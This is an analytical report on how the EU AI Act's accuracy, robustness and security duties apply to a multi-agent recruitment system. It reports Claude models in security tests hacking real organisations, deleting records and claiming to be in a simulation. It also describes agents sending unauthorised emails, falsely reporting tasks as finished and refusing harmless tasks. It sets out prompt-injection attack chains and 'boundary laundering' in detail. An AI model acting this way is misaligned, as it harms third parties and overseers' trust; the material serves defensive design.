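The Code defines responsibility within one company more precisely than EU law defines it among several. Companies that sign the Code must allocate four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that they do so properly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for allocating these tasks. A firm that combines agents from three suppliers can rely only on Article 25(4) and whatever terms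 it can negotiate, and a small firm has little power to negotiate with a supplier like Google.

The AI Office supervises Gemini but not the software firm's recruitment system. It has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU and what they had changed in response.

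### Do fixed roles suit agents that delegate?

Some legal scholars argue that the Act's basic assumptions do not fit agents. According to Nannini and colleagues' summary of this literature, the Act assumes separate products, unchanging risks and actors with fixed roles, while agents adapt, delegate and work through chains of tools. The degree-checking agent, for example, became a supplier to the recruitment system for a few seconds without its maker knowing, and it could have passed the job on to another agent. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, makes a similar point about AI in general, describing real supply chains as "often far more complex and dynamic" than the roles in the Act.

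Nannini and colleagues reply that a system's internal structure is largely irrelevant. In their view, the important factors are the field in which an agent works, its actions in the outside world and the people whose rights it affects. A provider should therefore begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the recruitment system, this would include reading CVs, saving scores in the supermarket's database and sending emails to applicants. The inventory would be the same if a single program did all the work.

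This reply is convincing about which duties apply. A wrongly rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether one agent or four made the mistake, and the Commission's one-system test is based on the same idea.

It is weaker on who must perform those duties. An inventory of effects shows that a candidate lost a job because of a false report about a university, but not whether the maker of the degree-checking agent owed anybody an accurate answer. A provider can also complete the inventory before the sale only if it knows which systems the agent will connect to, and it cannot know this when an orchestrator chooses its own partners.

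Nannini and colleagues accept a similar limit, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The same reasoning applies to untraceable delegation. The Act's roles work as long as one provider can answer for everything the system does, and a provider cannot do so if it lets unknown agents influence hiring decisions without any check. This limit seems reasonable for recruitment, because otherwise a rejected applicant would have nobody to hold responsible, though companies that want open marketplaces of agents may find it too strict.

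The EU's institutions have not settled this question. On 16 November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice.

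## Accuracy and robustness over many steps and agents

The firm that sells the four-agent recruitment system has to show that the whole system is accurate and robust. Testing the CV reader, the ranking agent, the email agent and the orchestrator separately is not enough, because errors accumulate over a long task and agents that check each other often make the same mistakes.

### How errors accumulate

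Suppose the system takes 20 steps to fill a vacancy, such as reading a CV, looking up a qualification and saving a score. If every step has to be right, and each is independently right with probability p, the whole task is right with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy of each step | All 20 steps right | All 20 right, with a check that catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | 82% |

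So if every component scores 99% in its own test, nearly one task in five still contains an error. The last column assumes that the system corrects every error the check catches and that the check never rejects a correct step.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that with a 99% chance of success at each step, the chance of a flawless run falls below half at 69 steps. The formula is only a baseline, because an agent can notice a mistake and still complete the run by fixing it, while an early error can make later ones more likely. If the CV reader records the wrong start date for a job, the ranking agent will miscalculate the candidate's experience, and the email agent may then give the wrong figure as the reason for a rejection.

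The same paper cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap must arise because difficult edits are likely to fail repeatedly. But earlier errors can also reduce later accuracy, which fell when researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20% to 48% of agents' failures on three sets of tasks resembled this pattern, though judging whether each step was correct was partly subjective.

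*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that a run usually either goes well or derails badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. Suppose the recruitment system fails on 18% of candidates in testing. If the failures are random, running the system again will usually correct them. If they all involve people with career breaks, a second run will fail on the same people, and the provider has a discrimination problem that the 82% success rate does not reveal.

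### Failures between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts studied about 150 of the recordings, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and the team used them to define 14 types of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the failures in the full collection. In a test on recordings that people had also labelled, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked.

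| Where the failure arose | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting differently from the agent's own reasoning |
| Checking the work | 24% | Checking it incorrectly |

In one run, an agent operating a phone did not tell the supervising agent the required username format, and the supervising agent did not ask. The system repeatedly tried and failed to log in, although each agent might have passed a test on its own.

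The checks were often superficial. One system's reviewing agents approved a chess program that compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that checked the program against the overall goal, that system's success rate on programming tasks rose by 15.6%.

The seven systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, but most ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are old models by late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence of how current products perform. The types of failure are likely to last longer, because a better model will not help an agent that never receives the information it needs.

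A later catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. A provider could use it to diagnose failures, but it would be less suitable as the basis for an alarm because it does not show how often the same communication problems occur in successful runs.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested how far one mistake can spread by planting an error in the first agent's instructions and counting how many other agents adopted it. In five of six multi-agent frameworks, every agent adopted the error, even in some frameworks that had a reviewer. An ordinary mistake might spread less easily, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. Still, the result shows that calling an agent a reviewer does not guarantee an effective check.

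### Comparing arrangements of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four arrangements of several agents, using the same instructions, tools and computing budget for each. The 260 configurations tested combine these five setups with six sets of tasks and nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 generations.

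| Arrangement | How it works | Average success | Error amplification in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their results without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
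| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The amplification figure of 17.2 is an estimate, from records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent. Their failure rate was 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53.4%. The amplification figure also had no statistically significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other features of the arrangements.

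The averages combine very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, the centralised arrangement raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research filings, news and operations in parallel. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the last, using independent agents cut success from 56.8% to 17.0%. Recruitment involves both kinds of work. Agents can read CVs in parallel, but a person or system has to compare all the candidates at the end.

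Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A recruitment system good enough to sell would presumably score well above that, so the firm should not assume that splitting the work among four agents makes it more accurate. The firm may have other reasons to split the work, such as giving each agent fewer permissions.

### Redundancy and shared errors

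With agents, the redundancy that Article 15(4) suggests might mean asking three of them whether a candidate meets the requirements and taking the majority view. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

or about 97%. If they always err on the same candidates, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the two extra agents add nothing except cost. In an intermediate case, all three misread the same 5% of CVs and their other errors are independent. The majority is then right about 94% of the time.

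Research suggests that models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of statements relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' majority vote was correct on 72.0% of 1,000 items, but would have been correct on about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. The best single model scored 71.8%.

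The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth can be estimated as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 votes. However many models with the same average correlation joined the panel, it could never be worth more than about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagreed about these items too, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible answers.

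Shared errors also appear in recruitment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job advertisements and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because an unusual human rating would make every model seem wrong in the same direction. The paper also compared 71 models in pairs on multiple-choice questions, which have a definite answer. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common.

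Newer models still fail on some of the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), so no method that picks one of the models' answers, by vote or otherwise, could have scored above 94.8%. The 95% interval for the share all models missed is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

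The same difficulty affects a single agent that checks another. Let p₁ and p₂ be their error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If an agent and its checker are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of cases, so the checker misses one error in ten. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will be wrong on about 4.2% of cases, and the checker misses about four errors in ten. It would then catch only about 60% of errors, not the 80% assumed in the table of 20 steps.

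Using a model from another developer may help less than expected. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined pairs of models from a set of 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state to detect whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these mixed pairs still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another type of classifier the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as their diversity. Chen found that a diverse group does better when quality is equal, so a provider should prioritise a checker's accuracy over its difference from the model it checks.

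Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that does not require knowing the correct answers. The provider gives both agents a claim and its opposite separately, for example "this candidate has more than two years' experience" and "this candidate has two years' experience or less". If both agents accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' written answers, the test exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors. It cannot expose the rest, in which both agents consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

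The number of agents is therefore poor evidence of redundancy under Article 15(4). The firm should have people check a sample of candidates and count how often all the agents are wrong at once. It will usually gain more from a backup that relies on different information, like the infrared beam in the lift. An ordinary program can calculate years of experience from dates, a university can confirm a degree, and a recruiter can telephone the candidate. Chen's limit does not apply to these backups, because they can supply an answer that none of the agents gave.

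### The 2026 test incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a fuller analysis. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Nobody was attacking the models, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

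Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it continued.

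Article 15 did not apply to these tests, because the models were not high-risk AI systems on the market. But the same kind of failure could occur in a high-risk system. For example, the recruitment firm might forget to delete the line "This is a test with fictional candidates" from the orchestrator's instructions. When a supermarket starts using the system, the email agent could then try out a rejection template on 300 real applicants, some of whom have already replied to earlier messages.

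Whether this is a robustness failure under Article 15(4) is debatable. One could argue that no component broke, because the email system worked, the agents followed their instructions, and a person made the only mistake. On this view, the problem belongs under risk management in Article 9 and human oversight in Article 14.

Article 15(4) probably covers the forgotten instruction, because the provision applies to errors and inconsistencies as well as faults. The forgotten instruction is an error, and it is inconsistent with the replies from real people. A resilient system would stop and ask a recruiter. Article 15(5) does not apply, because no third party tried to alter the system.

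A case like Opus 4.7's is harder. The model knew its target was real, but its instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack, so its mistake concerned permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. If every bad decision in a properly configured environment counted as an "error", Article 15(4) would cover almost anything an agent did wrong. Article 9 is a firmer basis for such cases, because an agent exceeding its authority is a foreseeable risk whatever the cause.

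Where Article 15(4) does apply, the system must be "as resilient as possible". When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the scenario was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real use. Still, a provider whose own tests showed such a gap would struggle to justify keeping the worse model. Even 30% is far too high to rely on the model alone. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. In the recruitment system, the firm could use ordinary software to hold back any large batch of rejections until a recruiter approves it.

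Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted the behaviour. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The recruitment firm could run such a test by giving the orchestrator a false description of its environment, removing a tool it needs, and recording whether it stops.

The incidents also illustrate how a check can repeat the error of the agent it is checking. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. But separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise it as real. This suggests giving a checking agent the evidence without the first agent's explanation.

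### What a provider could declare

For a system that acts over many steps, a provider could base the accuracy declaration in Article 15(3) on three measures. The task completion rate is the share of runs that achieve the goal. The harmful-action rate is the share of runs in which the agent does something it must not do, such as sending one candidate's CV to another. Consistency is how reliably the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.

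Suppose the firm tests two versions of its recruitment system on 200 past vacancies, five times each:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a correct shortlist | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Vacancies with a correct shortlist all five times | 130 of 200 (65%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Runs with a harmful action | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |

Most employers would prefer version B, because with version A, whether a candidate reaches the shortlist depends more on chance, and the system does something harmful six times as often. But if the firm declares only task completion, version A looks better.

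Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 metrics that measure more than average success. For consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, calculate its success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one with the same average success that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a high score alone does not show that an agent performs well.

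The study tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service and general research tasks, with five runs per task. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Even the newest models often succeeded on a task in one run and failed in another, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also change the result. However, the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones. The study used only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, so a provider cannot use its figures for a recruitment agent.

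Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score, because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. A provider should likewise report harmful actions separately from its overall score, and state how serious they were. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole run as well as its result. Otherwise, an agent that emailed CVs to a stranger before producing a perfect shortlist would count as a success.

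Measuring rare harm takes many tests. If a version took no harmful action in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 30 incidents in 10,000 shortlists. Five runs on the same vacancy are not fully independent, so the firm's 1,000 runs are weaker evidence.

Task completion best fits the legal term "accuracy". Consistency has a basis in Article 15(1), although its lifecycle duty may refer only to changes over time. A harmful action is also an incorrect output, and Article 13 separately requires the instructions to describe foreseeable risks. The firm should therefore declare all three figures, along with the models, tools and permissions used in the tests, since changing any of these could change the results. For harmful actions, it could start from the inventory of external actions that Nannini and colleagues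 recommend and define what counts as harmful for each.

The more an agent does alone, the better its figures must be. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable without supervision. Version A's errors may be tolerable if a recruiter reviews every shortlist, but each error reaches an applicant if the system invites and rejects candidates by itself.

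## Security of agents that use tools and instruct other agents

Prompt injection is a deliberate attack, unlike most of the failures in the previous section. The attacker hides an instruction in text that an agent will read. If the agent can send emails or give orders to other agents, one hidden sentence can do real harm, and no known training method prevents this completely.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

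Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. When a recruiter types a name into a search box, a well-written program passes the name to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model lacks this separation because it receives the software firm's instructions, the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens, and uses the whole sequence to generate its output.

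Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model not to obey any instructions between them. The model then has a strong tendency to ignore those instructions, but an attacker can search for wording that overcomes it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug.

The firm also cannot tell the model to ignore every request it finds in a CV. A good recruitment system should act on a request such as "Please contact me by email, as I am deaf", even though it is part of the data.

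### From a CV to the email agent

In the four-agent recruitment system, a hidden sentence could travel like this:

1. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV, asking for the other candidates' CVs to go to an outside address.
2. The CV reader copies the sentence into the notes of the candidate's record.
3. The orchestrator includes those notes when it asks the email agent to write to the candidate.
4. The email agent finds the sentence in a message from the orchestrator, whose instructions it is supposed to follow, and sends the CVs.

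Testing the agents separately would probably miss this. The CV reader cannot send emails, so a hidden instruction would look harmless in its test. The email agent never opens a CV, so a tester might not try hidden instructions on it.

The email agent in this example is a confused deputy, security researchers' term for a trusted program that uses its own rights on behalf of somebody who lacks them. The applicant has no access to the other CVs but doesn't need to steal a password to get them, because the email agent has access and nothing makes it check whose instructions it is following. In the logs, the theft would look like an authorised agent sending an email.

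In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system much like this one. One agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator directed both. The researchers asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database made the messaging agent also email the summary to an outside address, even though each of the three agents had its own protection against prompt injection.

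### Poisoned memory and tools

A hidden instruction can affect later tasks if the agent stores it. For two weeks, Shapira and colleagues let 20 researchers try to break a group of agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. One researcher persuaded another person's agent to help write rules for a chat server and keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added new ones. The agent then tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

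A recruitment system that remembers earlier vacancies has the same weakness. A sentence from one CV could enter its memory in March and affect a different vacancy in June, long after the recruiter deleted the CV.

Tools can also carry instructions, because a model chooses a tool by reading its description. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which files meant to teach an agent new skills contained injected instructions. Whoever supplies the recruitment firm with a tool, such as a service that checks degrees, can therefore influence the agents that use it, and could change the description after the firm has approved it.

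Some of the attacks needed no hidden text. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails because the stranger asked for it and said it was urgent. Another refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

The agents did resist many attempts. One decoded a disguised message meant to spread from agent to agent and refused to pass it on, and two agents warned each other about a researcher's suspicious requests. The study aimed to show that such breaches can happen, so it gives no failure rates. Its agents had far wider permissions than a careful firm would grant, so the study is better evidence of what a compromised agent can do than of how easily a commercial product fails.

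### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). The models worked as agents on tasks such as sorting emails and reviewing code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

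Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because the participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A job applicant would know much less. But the rates average the results of experts and beginners, and they leave out attacks that caused harm but did not hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. A skilled attacker who does not care about being discovered might therefore succeed more often than the published rates suggest.

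Using a different model for each agent would help only a little. The attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

Many developers have proposed defences that make the model more resistant to attacks or filter what it reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 of them, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get harmful answers. For most of the 12, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested against fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not designed for the specific defence. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text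 so that the model still follows it. The success rate of attacks against this defence rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. In selected scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every one. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences depended on a model behaving well or on detecting bad text, and none limited what the agent could do.

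### One per cent, a hundred times

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63,

or 63%. An attacker could send 100 applications under different names, and so could 100 applicants who each try once. The 1% is realistic. Anthropic measured that rate for its browser extension against an attacker who adapted and combined known techniques, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, which describes it as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

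Repeated attempts to attack a model are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The gap suggests that the model resists some attacks however often they are repeated. A provider therefore cannot calculate the risk of 100 attempts from the success rate of one, and has to test repeated attempts directly.

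The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is the developer's report on its tests of the model. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

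Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on a Claude Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, and Nasr and colleagues' results show that a near-zero rate can rise quickly when attackers adapt. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

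### Least privilege, enforced outside the model

If the firm cannot be sure that the model will refuse a malicious instruction, it can limit what the model is able to do. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent has only the rights its task requires. Nannini and colleagues stress that ordinary software must enforce those limits. A hidden sentence may override a line in the model's instructions such as "do not delete files". If the agent's connection to the email server has no delete command, the agent cannot use that connection to delete emails, whatever instructions it receives.

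For the recruitment system, the firm could make three changes:

- The CV reader outputs only fixed fields, such as dates, employers and qualifications, and has no free-text notes that could carry a sentence.
- The email agent can write only to the address on the candidate's own application form.
- It can use only approved templates, and cannot attach files.

The hidden sentence in the earlier example would then have no effect, however the models interpreted it. But the system would be less flexible. The deaf applicant's request would no longer reach the email agent unless the firm had thought to add a field for it, and somebody would have to keep the permissions up to date as the product changed.

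The same principle appears in OWASP's top ten risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025. The list also covers poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and failures that spread from one agent to the next. According to Nannini and colleagues' summary of OWASP's work, the most frequently reported category of threat is agents misusing tools and gaining excessive rights, which should be addressed where the system carries out actions rather than in the model.

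Permissions can also be wrong. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, points out that an overly generous policy grants too much access without warning, because the system has nothing else to compare the policy with. In its design, when one agent starts another, the system also checks the new agent's maximum rights against a signed record of the parent's limits, to confirm that they are a subset of the parent's. An orchestrator that may only read CVs could not create a helper that deletes them.

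This stops rights from growing as agents delegate, but it cannot correct initial permissions that were too broad. It also requires an orchestrator's limit to include everything its helpers may do, such as sending emails, which makes the orchestrator a more valuable target for attackers.

### Permission for each action

If an agent has a standing right to send emails, an attacker can exploit that right to make it send them when it should not. A stricter system issues a permission for each action. For example, when the recruiter schedules an interview with one candidate, the email agent receives the right to send that candidate one message, and the right expires after the message is sent. Nannini and colleagues recommend such permissions, along with logs that show whether a user or the AI started each action. They also recommend automatically reducing an agent's rights while it handles untrusted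 text.

The firm needs extra software to issue and withdraw the permissions, and it has to write the rule for deciding which ones to issue. Every action also takes slightly longer. If the orchestrator's model makes that decision after reading a CV, the attacker only has to manipulate the orchestrator.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design, deals with this by fixing the plan before any model reads untrusted text. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL splits the agent's work between two models. The planner sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program listing the steps. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. An ordinary program then carries out the steps, tracks the source of each piece of data, and can block an action that would send data to the wrong person.

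For example, if a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants, the planner writes three steps: fetch the records, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to Julie. An instruction hidden in a CV may corrupt the summary, but it cannot add another step to the plan.

This works for one agent, but in the experiment with Julie, the attack succeeded even though all three agents used CaMeL (without the optional rules on who may receive which data). The orchestrator put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its message to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user and wrote a program that sent an additional email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that, under mild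 assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message one agent sends another into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instruction. Ordinary software rejects any instruction that contains or depends on something a tool returned. The orchestrator would therefore write "send the attached text to the attached recipient" and pass the summary separately.

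To measure the cost, the team gave five models 97 office tasks divided among several agents, and then ran 949 attacks against each model.

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
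| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL on the individual agents used boundary laundering.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional performance loss from multi-CaMeL modest. That is fair for Claude Fable 5, which scored one percentage point lower than with CaMeL on each agent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 15 points lower. The comparison with no protection matters more to a provider, and even GPT-5.5 went from failing about one task in seven without protection to failing one in three with multi-CaMeL. Claude Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score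 fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to fix the plan before seeing any data. If a CV mentions that the candidate can only take phone calls until Friday, an ordinary agent can add a call to its plan, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the original plan allowed for one.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defence, so for that model the test shows CaMeL's drawbacks but no benefit. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 would resist attackers who adapt. Multi-CaMeL covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, not agents that communicate freely with each other, and its current software can miss some indirect ways in which data influences an instruction.

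### The rule of two

The "rule of two", which Meta proposed in 2025, is easier to apply. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes input from people the firm has no reason to trust.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent with all three can receive a malicious instruction, find valuable data and send it out. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has adopted the rule. According to Nannini and colleagues, its guidance on agents, published on 18 February 2026, was the first from an EU data protection authority to focus on how agents work and not only on what they produce. The guidance concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, so following it does not establish compliance with the AI Act, but it is good evidence of what a European regulator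 considers sensible.

The recruitment system has all three properties, because it reads strangers' CVs, holds candidates' personal data and sends emails. The firm might try to comply by splitting the work between a CV reader with only the first two properties and an email agent with only the last two. Each agent would then satisfy the rule, but the hidden sentence could still pass from one to the other. The firm should therefore apply the rule to the whole system or prevent untrusted text from passing between the agents.

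The rule also treats sending an interview reminder and wiping a database as the same kind of risk. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and posts on the firm's public website could publish something defamatory without access to private data.

### Human confirmation

An agent that needs all three properties needs a person to approve its important actions. Some actions, such as emailing 300 CVs to a stranger, cannot be undone. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is not enough where the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

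If a vacancy produces 300 emails and a recruiter spends ten seconds approving each one, the task takes 50 minutes, and few people will still be reading carefully by the end. The firm could require approval only for emails that reject somebody or contain personal data, and let interview reminders go out automatically. Nannini and colleagues also suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. The system could then keep reading new CVs while a rejection waits for the recruiter.

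The approval screen must get its information from the email software, not from the agent. In the competition, successful attacks usually left no trace in the agent's final reply, and Shapira and colleagues saw agents report that they had finished tasks when they had not. A recruiter who reads "Send interview details to Maria?" cannot tell from that question if the message is really going to somebody else with 40 CVs attached.

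Nannini and colleagues cite research warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. A provider that adds an approval button instead of fixing the permissions creates this legal risk.

### Which agent may instruct which

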